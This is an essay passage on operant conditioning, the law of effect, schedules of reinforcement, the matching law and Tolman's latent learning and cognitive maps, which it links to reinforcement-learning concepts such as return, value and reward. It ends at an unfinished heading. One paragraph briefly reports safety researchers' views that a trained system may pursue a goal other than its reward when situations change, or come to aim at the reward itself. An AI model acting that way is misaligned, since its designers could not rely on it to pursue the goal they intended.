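# Does reinforcement alone explain learned behaviour? Operant conditioning, reinforcement learning and the inference of goals from reward

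## Reinforcement, reward and goals: the basic terms

A rat that has eaten at the far end of a maze will run there again when someone puts it back at the entrance. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an action change how likely the animal is to repeat it. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, trains programs on the same principle, with numerical rewards instead of food. Engineers have used it to train robots, programs that play board games and, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models*, language models such as ChatGPT.

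We could explain the rat's run by saying that it has gone this way before and food followed, that it expects food, or that it wants food and runs in order to get it. Most people would give all three explanations together, and all three can be true, since the earlier feedings may well have produced the expectation. But the first explanation refers only to events that an observer could have recorded. The full sequence of such events (the situations the rat has met, what it did in them and what followed) is its history of reinforcement. With the other two explanations, we attribute to the rat something it has as it runs, an expectation or a desire.

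Few people would deny that the feedings changed the rat in some way. In *Animal Intelligence*, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911) made a version of this claim his first law of behaviour. It says that if an animal responds differently to the same situation on two occasions, the animal must have changed in between. Here, an internal state means anything inside a learner that carries the effect of past events into present behaviour. Every learner has internal states in this minimal sense. People disagree about whether an explanation of the rat's run has to mention them, and whether any of them should be given a name like "expectation" or "goal".

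### Puzzle boxes and the law of effect

Thorndike's evidence came largely from cats. He shut a hungry cat in a small box with food outside. The cat could open the door from inside by clawing at a loop, turning a button or pressing a lever. Most of the cats squeezed at every gap, bit the bars and clawed at anything loose, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without a break, and paid little attention to the food. Sooner or later some movement happened to open the door. Thorndike then put the cat back and timed it again.

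Thorndike's cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape from box A on its first trial, then 30, 90 and 60 on the next three. On the last three of its 24 trials it took 6, 6 and 7 seconds. By then it had stopped making useless movements and made the useful one quickly and exactly. Thorndike wrote that the resulting pleasure "stamped in" the successful impulse. Learning speed varied between boxes. Some cats came close to learning from a single success when the box opened with a lever or a string outside the bars, but five of the eight cats he tried with the thumb latch never learned to open it.

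Thorndike opened one box himself whenever the cat inside licked itself or, with other cats, scratched itself. The cats learned to lick themselves even though the box had no catch and licking could not move the door. Over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with the tongue out. Thorndike admitted that he did not know why.

He drew the law of effect from results like these. If an animal makes several responses in the same situation, and satisfaction accompanies or closely follows one of them, then, other things being equal, the connection between the situation and that response grows stronger. The response becomes more likely when the situation returns. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the more the connection changes.

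Thorndike defined "satisfaction" by an animal's behaviour rather than its feelings. A satisfying state of affairs is one that "the animal does nothing to avoid", and that it often acts to reach or keep. It need not be good for the animal; his examples include overeating and drunkenness. The delay between the act and the satisfaction also matters. He expected that a cat would almost certainly never form the habit of prompt escape if turning a button opened the door only after five hundred seconds.

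Another psychologist, Stevenson Smith, had proposed that repetition alone could explain learning, without any appeal to consequences. Because the successful act ends the trial, it occurs in every trial and so becomes a habit. Thorndike answered with a calculation. Suppose an animal has three possible acts, only one of which opens the door, and tries each failing act six times before moving on to another. Averaged over the possible orders, the successful act occurs only a third as often as either failure. If repetition alone built habits, the animal would get worse, so something about the outcome must favour the act that worked.

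### Skinner's operant

B. F. Skinner entered graduate school meaning to extend the work of Ivan Pavlov and John Watson, who had analysed behaviour as a response to the stimulus that came before it. Vargas (2004), in *Contingencies over B. F. Skinner's Discovery of Contingencies*, recounts how Skinner gradually developed an apparatus in response to his data, and with it could see that what came after the behaviour determined what his rats did. The science he built on this finding does not use hypothesised inner agencies to explain behaviour.

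Skinner used the term "operant" for behaviour that "operates upon the environment to produce consequences" (*Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021). Reinforcement is the process by which such a consequence makes the behaviour that produced it more likely. A reinforcer is an event, such as the arrival of food, that has this effect on an animal or person.

An account of an operant needs three terms. In a passage from *Contingencies of Reinforcement* on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's website, Skinner named them as the occasion on which a response occurs, the response itself and the reinforcing consequences. He called the relations among them the contingencies of reinforcement, now usually known as the three-term contingency. More plainly, the terms are situation, action and consequence. For example, a rat in the experimental chamber that Skinner invented gets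 a treat for pressing a lever, but only after a light has come on. The light is the situation, the press is the action and the treat is the consequence. If we left the light out of the account, we could not explain why the rat presses the lever when it does and not a minute earlier.

*The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, in American Scientist, describes a pigeon pecking a key wired to a food tray. Even one delivery of food straight after a peck raises the rate of pecking, as long as the bird stays hungry. Disconnecting the tray reverses the effect, and the rate falls to its original level or lower. Food counts as a reinforcer for this bird only while it has this effect on pecking, which depends on the bird being hungry.

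### The same maze as a reinforcement-learning problem

In reinforcement learning, the learner is a program instead of a rat. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), divides the problem into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step t, the agent receives a state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later, the environment returns a reward, Rₜ₊₁, and a new state, Sₜ₊₁.

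In the maze, the state can be the square the program is on, and the actions are moves to neighbouring squares. The reward is a single number, which a designer might set at +1 for arriving at the food square and 0 for every other move. In the basic theory, the state must include everything in the past that affects the future, so if the food alternates between two corners, the state must also include where the food was last time.

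The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which maps each state to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. Sutton and Barto compare it to what psychologists call a set of stimulus–response associations, and point out that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour.

What makes one policy better than another is the reward it collects over time. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later ones counting for less:

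Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ nears 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. With γ at 0.9, a run that reaches the food on its third move has a return of 0.9², or 0.81, while a run that takes ten moves has a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39.

Details like this one determine what the program learns. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot gets a reward of +1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement. The designer wanted it to escape quickly, but every escape earns a return of 1, however long it takes. Discounting would fix this, as would a reward of −1 for every step, under which a three-step escape earns −3 and a ten-step escape −10.

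Value is the return to expect from a state, given a policy:

v_π(s) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Here π is the policy and E_π is the average over all possible outcomes when the agent follows it. If the agent heads straight for the food and γ is still 0.9, a square one move from the food has a value of 1, the square before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81, although none of these squares contains food. If the agent moves at random, the same squares have lower values because it takes longer, on average, to reach the food. The environment does not supply these values, so the agent has to estimate them, for instance by averaging the returns that followed its earlier visits to each square, and its estimates can be wrong.

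Value is the closest equivalent in this scheme to the rat's expectation of food, but it predicts numerical reward. Some agents also have a model, which predicts the state and reward that an action will bring, and can use it to evaluate a route before taking it. Agents can learn values and policies from experience through different algorithms, many of which are compatible with the law of effect.

### Reinforcer, reward and goal

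In everyday speech, people use "reward" to mean the treat, the score or the goal, but in the maze these are three different things.

The pellet that strengthens the rat's running is a reinforcer, an object or event in the world. The +1 that the program receives is a reward, a number that the training process assigns to a step or an outcome. Sutton and Barto say that their reward is not an object or event in the agent's surroundings. Its closest counterpart in an animal would be a signal inside the brain, though they think it unlikely that any brain has one master signal of this kind. They also acknowledge that a single number, positive or negative, fits poorly with the evidence that animals use different brain mechanisms for attractive and unpleasant things.

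A reinforcer can change behaviour without rewarding the animal for something it did. In Pavlovian experiments, food or a puff of air arrives regardless of what the animal does, and it still produces lasting changes in behaviour.

A goal is the outcome that a learner's behaviour is organised to bring about, even when the situation changes. A rat that runs down its usual corridor to food may have food as its goal, or it may have learned only a sequence of turns. If the corridor is blocked, a rat with food as its goal should look for another route, while a rat that has learned only the turns has no particular reason to. Sutton and Barto use the word differently. In their framework, the reward signal defines the goal of the problem, and the agent's objective is stipulated to be maximising reward. This definition specifies the task the designer has set, but not which outcome the trained agent's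 behaviour is organised to bring about.

In Skinner's "negative reinforcement", a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant, as when an animal learns to switch off a shock. This is often confused with a negative reward in reinforcement learning, which is a number below zero. The word "control" is also a common source of confusion, because psychologists say that the environment controls the animal's behaviour, while engineers say that the agent controls its environment.

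### Three questions about goals

Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In their slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, they are more guarded about whether one number is an adequate notion of a goal: "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". Even where it is adequate, the designer has to choose the right signal, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and still lose the game.

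Training on a reward may not produce the goal that the designer had in mind, even when the reward itself is faultless. Suppose a program receives +1 for reaching the food, and the food is always in the north-east corner during training. A program that heads for the food and a program that heads for the north-east corner will collect the same reward, so training does not favour either one. The two will behave differently only if someone moves the food.

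The remaining question is whether an observer can tell what a learner's goal is by watching its behaviour. Economists are familiar with this problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) separates the forward problem of computing a good policy from the inverse problem of inferring preferences from observed behaviour. It describes the defining concern of econometrics as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would have produced the same observations. When the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses, the hypotheses are underdetermined. For example, someone who has only seen the rat run to a north-east corner with food in it cannot yet tell whether it is running to the food or to the corner.

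Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, and the main positions on reinforcement and goals differ partly because they start from different questions. Skinner and his followers hold that a history of reinforcement is enough to explain what an organism does. Their cognitive critics hold that some learning makes no sense unless the learner has internal states, such as expectations or a map of the maze. Most reinforcement-learning researchers keep the principle that consequences drive learning, but build agents that learn by using value estimates and sometimes models of their environment. Some in that field make the bolder claim that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence in general. Some safety researchers argue that a system's goal cannot simply be inferred from its reward, because a trained system can perform perfectly in training and competently pursue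 something else when the situation changes. Others expect that a capable enough system will come to aim at the reward itself, and their opponents reply that reward shapes an agent without thereby becoming its goal. Researchers who study the insides of brains and neural networks hope to settle some of these disputes by finding the relevant states directly.

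## Skinner's case that a history of reinforcement is enough

Skinner argued that a science of behaviour can explain, predict and control what an animal does without describing the changes that learning makes inside it, because past events that an observer can record produce those changes. He did not deny that the changes occur.

### The middle link

In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950), Skinner defined "theory" narrowly, as any explanation of an observed fact that appeals to events somewhere else, described in different terms and measured differently, if at all. This included explanations that appealed to changes in the nervous system, to mental events such as expecting food, or to the unobserved quantities that psychologists of the time placed between stimulus and response. Skinner did not claim that such explanations were false, but he argued that if we say a rat runs because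 it expects food, we still have to explain the expectation, which is at least as hard as explaining the running. Meanwhile, we feel we have an answer and stop looking for the events that produced the behaviour.

Skinner developed the argument in his 1953 textbook, *Science and Human Behavior*, with the example of thirst. The causal chain has three links: someone withholds water from an animal, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. If our only evidence for the thirst is that the animal drinks, then "it drinks because it is thirsty" just describes the drinking twice. If our evidence is that the animal has gone without water, we are already relying on its history. And we can use thirst to control the drinking only if we can make the animal thirsty, which we do by withholding water or adding salt to its food.

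In symbols (ours, not Skinner's), suppose a history H determines an inner state I, so that I = f(H), and the state determines behaviour B, so that B = g(I). Then B = g(f(H)), which expresses behaviour as a function of history alone. Skinner did not dispute that inner states exist, but he considered them irrelevant to what he called a functional analysis, an account that relates behaviour directly to the external conditions controlling it.

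He conceded that if we had independent information about the middle link, we could predict the drinking without knowing the history. He thought this would even be preferable, since the state exists now and the history may be long past. But he thought such information was rarely available. He expected that neuroscience would one day supply more of it, and that the chain of neural events would still lead back to causes outside the animal.

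### Purposes and private events

Skinner treated purposes in the same way. Suppose a man walks down the street to post a letter. The posting has not happened yet, so it cannot be causing the walk. Skinner said the man walks because of what followed similar walks in the past. When the man states his purpose, he is making a prediction based on long experience of himself, and he can be wrong. He may have a letter in his hand and post it, yet walk that way mainly because he has met someone important to him there before.

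Skinner applied this to a pigeon that has learned to peck a spot on the wall. When the experimenter removes the spot, the bird goes back to the same place, raises its head and cocks its eye, and seems to be looking for the spot. Skinner argued that the spot had regularly come before food and had therefore become a conditioned reinforcer, an event that reinforces because it has been paired with another reinforcer. Seeing the spot had strengthened the movements that brought it into view, and those movements continue until extinction, the decline in a response that no longer brings a reinforcer.

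This refutes the idea that a future event causes present behaviour. But people who explain the walk by a purpose usually mean that the man has a present state that represents the letter being posted. Against that explanation, Skinner has to rely on the argument about the middle link.

Skinner included thoughts and feelings in science, unlike some behaviourists. He treated a toothache as an event like any other, except that only one person has direct access to it. Other people teach a child to say "my tooth aches" by relying on signs they can see, such as a damaged tooth or a hand held to the jaw. Because these signs are imperfect, people report private events less reliably than public ones.

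Thinking can also be behaviour on a scale too small for others to notice. In one of Skinner's examples, a person imagines a cube painted red on all sides and cut into 27 smaller cubes, then works out how many of the pieces have three red faces. Many people solve this by "seeing" the pieces and counting them silently. Skinner accepted that the private seeing makes the counting easier, and so has some causal role, but he denied that it starts the chain of causes. He argued that we may think before we act, but that both the thought and the act are due to the same earlier variables.

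Skinner's opponents give inner events a larger role. Moore (2013) quotes the philosophers Elliott Sober, who holds that mental states are inner causes of behaviour, and Jerry Fodor, who holds that the structure of the mind organises behaviour. To decide between them and Skinner in a given case, an experimenter would need to change the thought without changing the history of reinforcement. Skinner thought no one yet had a way to do this.

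### Selection by consequences

If no inner agent causes behaviour, something else has to explain why behaviour is so well suited to its results. In *Selection by consequences* (first published in 1981), Skinner argued that selection explains this at three levels. Natural selection gives a species behaviour that helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, but that behaviour works well only in conditions like those in which it evolved. Operant conditioning lets an individual acquire behaviour for new conditions. Cultures evolve through the effects of their practices on the group.

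Skinner thought that explaining a person's acts by their future results is the same mistake as saying that a spider spins a web because the web will catch a fly. The spider spins because webs caught food for earlier spiders. In *Upon Further Reflection*, a later collection quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2020), Skinner wrote that people resist his approach because it has "no place for a person as an initiating agent".

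The comparison with evolution also suggests a limit to his argument. Darwin could explain adaptation without knowing how parents pass traits to their offspring. But biologists still thought inheritance mattered, and once they understood genes they could explain much that selection alone left open. Similarly, even if consequences select behaviour, it may still be worth asking what preserves the result of that selection from one day to the next.

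### Shaping and schedules

Even if reinforcement strengthens only what an animal already does, it can produce new behaviour when an experimenter reinforces small steps towards it. Skinner called this shaping. To get a pigeon to peck a spot, the experimenter first gives it food for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving towards it, then for coming closer and for moving its head forward, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. A hungry bird that is used to the apparatus usually learns to do this in two or three minutes, whereas an experimenter who waited for a complete peck might wait for days or weeks.

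Shaping can also happen unintentionally. In one of Skinner's examples, a busy mother ignores her child's quiet requests and answers the loud ones. Once she gets used to the new volume, she answers only requests that are louder still. The child ends up whining and shouting, and the mother may not realize that she taught the child to do this.

Once an animal has learned a response, its pattern depends heavily on the rule by which reinforcers arrive. According to the 2015 edition of *Schedules of Reinforcement*, by Charles Ferster and Skinner, Skinner was amazed to see responses increase under one of his early intermittent schedules, in which only some responses bring food. Four simple schedules have become standard:

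| Schedule | When a peck brings food | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | The first peck after a set time, such as five minutes | A pause after food, then faster pecking |
| Variable interval | The first peck after a time that varies around an average | A steady rate with few pauses |
| Fixed ratio | Every nth peck, such as every fiftieth | A high rate, with a pause after food |
| Variable ratio | A peck after a number that varies around an average | A very high, steady rate |

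Pigeons on a variable-interval schedule averaging five minutes pecked two or three times a second for up to fifteen hours, never pausing for more than about 20 seconds. On a variable-ratio schedule, a pigeon may peck five times a second for many hours. Slot machines also pay out on a variable-ratio schedule, and Skinner argued that this schedule explains a compulsive gambler's persistence better than long-term winnings or losses do.

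These results are good evidence for his approach because the experimenter can change the pattern by changing the rule. He also used schedules to challenge a rival explanation of extinction. Some theorists held that each response builds up an internal "reaction inhibition", which gradually suppresses responding, and that harder responses build up more of it. In an experiment described in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, the experimenter suspended a pigeon in a jacket and moved the key nearer or further away. The bird pecked slowly when it could barely reach the key, but its rate rose at once when the key moved closer, with no sign of inhibition left over from the harder pecks.

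Skinner suspected that responding falls in extinction partly because the situation has become unfamiliar, since the animal has rarely gone so long without food while responding. If so, longer gaps between reinforcers during training should make extinction slower. After training with gaps of up to two minutes, a pigeon's extinction curve ran for eight hours. After training with gaps that averaged five minutes and sometimes exceeded 21, another extinction curve contained about twice as many responses. After more training of this kind, a pigeon made over 6,000 pecks without food and with little change in rate.

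This is an impressive use of history to predict behaviour, but it counts against only one theory of an inner state. The same paper describes pigeons that had learned to peck at a complex pattern and then did not see it for four years. When it reappeared, one pecked within two seconds, at the exact spot that had once brought food, and made about 700 pecks in the next hour. Something in the bird had preserved the effect of training. Skinner could leave it undescribed only because he knew how the bird had been trained four years before.

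His experiments on matching colours raise a different difficulty. A pigeon saw a red or green key in the middle and had to peck whichever side key was the same colour. All ten birds tested with his improved procedure learned to do this. But when food followed correct choices only occasionally, one bird began to peck when the middle key was red and ignore that key when it was green, and it still collected every reinforcer. Skinner had been reinforcing matching but found a preference for red, which he removed by temporarily reinforcing the opposite choice. The contingencies had allowed more than one solution, so describing the task as "matching" did not establish which one the bird would learn.

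### The matching law

Skinner had noticed that pigeons with two keys come to distribute their pecks according to the probability of reinforcement. He attributed this to the reinforcement of switching keys rather than to an inner act of choosing. If a timer occasionally makes food available on one key or the other, the key that the bird has just left becomes more likely to produce food as time passes. Switching therefore brings food more often than staying, so reinforcement can strengthen it.

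Richard Herrnstein gave the relation a precise form. In an earlier experiment, his pigeons had to make a minimum number of pecks on both keys to get food, and their pecks divided in nearly the proportion required. For *Relative and absolute strength of response* (1961), he put each key on its own variable-interval schedule and varied how much of the food came from each. The birds' share of pecks on a key closely followed the share of reinforcers they got from it. Tufts University's *The organization of choice behavior* gives the rule, now called the matching law, which we can write as:

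B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the rates of responding on the two keys, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates of reinforcement. If the first key yields 40 reinforcers an hour and the second yields 20, the predicted share of pecks on the first key is 40 / (40 + 20), or two thirds. A bird that pecks 3,000 times an hour should therefore peck the first key about 2,000 times. Later experimenters often found a somewhat more even split, so researchers now usually add a term for the animal's sensitivity to the difference in reinforcement rates.

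Herrnstein extended the rule to a single response by counting all the other reinforcers available in the situation:

B = k × r / (r + rₑ)

The constant k is the highest rate the response can reach, and rₑ is the rate of reinforcement from all other sources. Suppose k is 100 pecks a minute and pecking yields 20 reinforcers an hour. The formula predicts 50 pecks a minute if other sources also yield 20 reinforcers an hour, but only 20 pecks a minute if they yield 80. As McDowell (1982) explains, the same reinforcement supports more responding in a barren environment than in a rich one. To predict a response, we therefore need to know what else the environment offers, as well as the history of that response.

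An animal that matches does not always get as much food as it can. On two variable-interval keys it nearly does, so the results do not distinguish matching from maximising. The two are easier to tell apart when one key delivers food on a ratio schedule and the other on an interval schedule. Suppose a bird makes 3,600 pecks an hour and can switch keys instantly. The ratio key delivers food once every 60 pecks on average, and the interval key makes food available 30 times an hour and holds it until the bird pecks.

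To maximise, the bird should work mostly on the ratio key and check the other often but briefly. With nine tenths of its pecks on the ratio key, it gets 54 reinforcers there and most of the 30 available on the other, or about 80 in all. To match, it has to divide its pecks about evenly, which gets it 30 from each key, or 60 in all. When Herrnstein and Gene Heyman gave pigeons this kind of choice in 1979, the birds came closer to matching than to maximising. A history of reinforcement can therefore lead an animal to behave in a way that gets it less food than another way it could easily adopt.

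### Is the principle circular?

Skinner's account depends on knowing which events are reinforcers. To classify an event, we make it depend on a response and see whether the response becomes more frequent. Skinner saw nothing circular in this. But he accepted that it would be circular to say that food strengthens pecking because it is a reinforcer, if we call it a reinforcer because it strengthens pecking.

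Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gave a fuller reply in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950). If we find that sugar pellets increase a rat's lever-pressing, we can predict that they will also increase chain-pulling or running down an alley. This prediction could turn out to be false, so it is not just a restatement of the definition. Meehl called a reinforcer that works in this way "trans-situational", and he considered the claim that all reinforcers are trans-situational to be an empirical one.

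David Premack showed that the claim needs a qualification. In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws* (1959), he argued that we should compare how often an animal performs each activity when it is free to choose. Suppose it does A more than B, and B more than C. The opportunity to do A will reinforce both B and C, the opportunity to do B will reinforce C but not A, and the opportunity to do C will reinforce neither of the others. The same activity can therefore reinforce one behaviour and not another. We might miss this if we looked only at A and C, and conclude that some things are reinforcers and others are not.

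In 1962, Premack tested this on rats with a running wheel and a water tube. When the rats were short of water but could run freely, they ran more if running gave them access to water. When they had plenty of water but little access to the wheel, they drank more if drinking unlocked the wheel. Either activity could reinforce the other, depending on which the rat was currently more likely to do. In 1974, William Timberlake and James Allison refined the rule by showing that even a less likely activity can act as a reinforcer if the schedule keeps the animal below its usual amount of that activity.

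The charge of circularity therefore fails, because an experimenter can first measure an animal's free behaviour and then use it to predict the effect of a contingency. The prediction also uses no mental terms. But it depends on the animal's present preferences, which a record of the consequences of its past responses does not provide.

### The animals that drifted

Keller Breland worked on some of Skinner's pigeon research in the early 1940s and later went into business with his wife Marian, training animals for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they reported that some animals learned a trick and then began to spoil it. A raccoon learned to put a coin in a metal box for food. When it had to deposit two coins, it held on to them, rubbed them together and dipped them in and out of the box. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", but over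 weeks they started dropping the coins on the way, rooting at them and tossing them in the air.

Rubbing and rooting produced no food and delayed its delivery. On a simple reading of the law of effect, these acts should have disappeared. Instead they became more frequent, especially when the animals were hungrier. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", because the learned behaviour moved towards the way each species naturally handles food.

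Behaviourists had two answers. Skinner pointed out that natural selection also shapes behaviour, so an act may be strong because of the history of the species. Others explained the drift by Pavlovian conditioning. The coin had regularly come before food, so the animal began to treat it like food. Timberlake and colleagues supported this in 1982 with rats, which seized and chewed ball bearings that signalled food, even when the food came whether or not they touched the bearings.

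Neither answer requires the raccoon to expect or want anything, so the drift offers little direct support to Skinner's cognitive critics. But it does count against the idea that an individual's history of reinforcement is enough to explain its behaviour. In his 1953 textbook, Skinner had described behaviour with a fixed genetic form as rare in vertebrates, and said that most other behaviour could be shaped from largely undifferentiated material. The Brelands found that inherited behaviour interfered with tasks they had trained using his methods.

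### Chomsky's objection

Skinner extended his principles most ambitiously in *Verbal Behavior* (1957), where he applied them to language. The linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed the book in 1959. He accepted that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have clear meanings in an experiment with a rat and a lever, but argued that the terms lose those meanings in Skinner's account of speech.

One of his examples was a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner could say that some subtle property of the painting controls the response. But the person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or asked whether a companion remembered last summer's camping trip. In each case, we could find a suitable property or association. We identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so it does not help us predict the response.

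Chomsky made a similar complaint about reinforcement. In the laboratory, reinforcement can be a food pellet that arrives at a known moment, but *Verbal Behavior* extends the term to cases such as a writer's thought of readers who will not be born for centuries. Chomsky concluded that saying something reinforces a person, in this extended sense, only means that the person wants or likes it. He also argued that children could not learn the grammar of their language as they do, from limited and varied examples, unless they brought a good deal of structure to the task.

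The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale defended Skinner against Chomsky in 1970. He argued that *Verbal Behavior* presents the hypothesis that the processes found in the laboratory also control speech. In his view, Skinner meant his terms literally, and the hypothesis was not empty just because no one had tested it yet. Several variables can control a remark together, including the audience, the speaker's present condition and what has followed similar remarks before. MacCorquodale also complained that Chomsky had attacked doctrines that other behaviourists held but Skinner did not.

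He was right that causes can be complicated, and an observer's failure to predict the word "Dutch" does not show that the speaker's history played no part in it. But this defence does not answer Chomsky's main point. An explanation in terms of stimuli and reinforcers has content only if someone can identify them before the response. Skinner did this with his pigeons, and therapists do it when they teach a child to ask for a toy by handing it over after each request. *Verbal Behavior* offers no way to do it for most ordinary conversation.

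New sentences are also hard to explain by a history of reinforcement. Skinner suggested that reinforcement strengthens small elements of behaviour, such as speech sounds, wherever they occur, so that speakers can recombine them. This may explain why a slip of the tongue mixes two words, but not why speakers accept some new combinations as sentences and reject others made of the same parts.

### Can we leave out the middle link?

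Skinner's opening argument is valid. If the history determines the state and the state determines the behaviour, then the history determines the behaviour. But it does not follow that we can find the relation between history and behaviour, or apply it to new cases, without considering the state.

Neal Miller, an American psychologist, illustrated this in 1959, also using thirst. An experimenter can make a rat drink by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. The experimenter can then measure how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, or how much bitter quinine it will tolerate in the water. Relating each treatment directly to each measure requires nine relations. If all three treatments act through a single state of thirst, we need only six, three linking the treatments to thirst and three linking thirst to the measures.

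If thirst is a single state, we can also predict that two treatments that make the rat drink equally should make it press the lever equally fast. If they do not, there is no single state of the kind we assumed. If we assumed only nine separate relations, we would have no reason to expect either result.

In practice, Skinner sometimes relied on a middle link. He prepared his pigeons by reducing them to 80 per cent of their free-feeding weight, and he treated two birds at that weight as equally ready for the experiment even if they had reached it through different sequences of meals. He could do so because weight is a present condition that anyone can measure without watching the bird peck, and he had said that such independent information would be acceptable.

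Skinner's objection to inner causes is therefore best read as a demand for evidence. Someone who says a rat runs because of an expectation should be able to say how the expectation arose and what else the rat will do because of it. Skinner's opponents tried to meet this demand with experiments on latent learning and outcome devaluation. In latent learning, rats seem to learn a maze before they find any food there. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the food unattractive and then watches whether the rat still works for it.

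## The case that learning needs internal states

Edward Tolman taught at Berkeley from 1918, considered himself a behaviourist and spent much of his career running rats through mazes. He accepted that psychologists should base their theories on what animals do, but he did not think psychologists could explain a rat's run without asking what the rat had learned to expect.

Tolman criticised stimulus–response (S–R) theory, which treats learning as the strengthening of connections between a situation and a response, as in Thorndike's law of effect. A former student, quoted in *Place vs. Response Learning*, remembered Tolman telling a class that the theory needed an "O", for the organism, between the S and the R, and that the R should become a "B", for behaviour, since animals perform acts rather than muscle twitches. Tolman then grinned and called it the "SOB" theory.

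Skinner was not really a stimulus–response (S–R) theorist. According to Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, persistent errors in psychology textbooks include calling him one and saying that he thought reinforcement was necessary for learning. Tolman's chief opponent was Clark Hull of Yale, who for much of his career did think reinforcement was necessary for learning.

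### Learning a maze without food

In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik reported an experiment in which three groups of hungry rats ran a maze full of dead ends once a day. Doors and curtains kept the rats from seeing far ahead. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11 onward.

If food is what strengthens the correct turns, the rats in this last group should have begun to learn only on day 11. They should then have improved as gradually as the always-fed rats had in their first days, as Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, explains. The rats came upon the food only after finishing their run on day 11, so day 12 was the first on which it could affect their turns. UCF's *Psych in Real Life* gives these averages for wrong turns:

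| Group | Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food every day | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from day 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| Never any food | 30 | 16 | 16 |

After a single meal in the maze, the rats did as well as rats that had eaten there eleven times. The figures are safer to read as proportions than as counts, because a redrawn graph in Tufts' *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* labels the same 0-to-30 scale as average time multiplied by five.

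Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the maze all along and had no reason to hurry through it until there was food. He called this latent learning. In his view, reinforcement mainly affects whether an animal uses what it knows.

The experiment does not show that the rats learned without any reinforcement. The unfed rats also cut their errors by nearly half in the first ten days, and the relief of leaving the maze and returning to the home cage may have acted as reinforcement. *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957) tested another explanation, which requires neither food nor a map. On this account, a rat grows tired of a dead end it has just explored and avoids it next time. Since every run must eventually follow the correct path, the rat also gets more practice on that path than on any dead end.

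These proposals may explain how the unfed rats learned the route, but not why they used it so little until they had found food.

Kenneth Spence, an ally of Hull's, and Ronald Lippitt obtained a similar result in 1940. They let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explore a Y-shaped maze with food in one arm and water in the other. When they later made some rats hungry and others thirsty, the hungry ones tended to go to the food and the thirsty ones to the water on their first run. But when the same experimenters trained thirsty rats in a similar maze in 1946, the rats learned nothing useful about the food they passed, and they still went to the water when they later became hungry. Latent learning therefore occurs only under some conditions, and a theory of it must also explain why it fails under others.

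### Tolman's maps

Tolman gathered this and other evidence in "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948). Both sides agreed, as *Goals and Habits in the Brain* points out, that rats make fewer errors and reach the food sooner with experience. They disagreed about the cause. Tolman compared his opponents' view of the brain to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming calls from the senses to outgoing messages to the muscles. He preferred to compare the brain to a map control room, which works incoming information into a rough map of routes and places that determines the animal's response.

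The best-known evidence for such a map comes from a 1946 experiment by Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish. They trained rats to cross a round table, enter an alley and follow a path with several turns to some food. Then they blocked the alley and opened 18 others that radiated from the table. A rat that had only learned to run down the original alley should have chosen one beside it, since those looked and felt most similar, but few did. The most common choice, made by 36 per cent of the rats, was an alley that led almost straight to where the food had been.

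This result is weaker than its fame suggests. According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, several later studies failed to reproduce it, and stimulus–response learning could explain it. The original room also had a lamp near the food, so a rat could have learned to head for the lamp without having a map.

Tolman distinguished narrow "strip maps", which cover a single route, from broad maps, which also show how places relate to each other. A rat with a strip map does well until something changes. He thought strong motivation or too much repetition of one route could narrow a map. The effect of strong motivation would account for the thirsty rats that ignored the food.

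It is less clear what Tolman thought a map was. He wrote that "something like a field map of the environment" becomes established in the rat's brain, and most later writers have taken him to mean a real representation. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues instead that the map was a metaphor for the causes of behaviour that psychologists could study without physiology. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps in the remaining 12 years of his career, and he described his theoretical concepts as "merely an aid to thinking". This interpretation fits his later work, though it requires us to read his remark about the brain rather loosely.

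Tolman's theory also had trouble explaining action, because a map shows where the food is but does not by itself make the rat go there. Edwin Guthrie, another S–R theorist, complained in 1935 that the theory left the rat "buried in thought" at the choice point. Tolman could answer that a hungry rat will go where it expects food, but he then needed a rule, such as Hull had, for combining the expectation with the hunger.

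### Hull's reply

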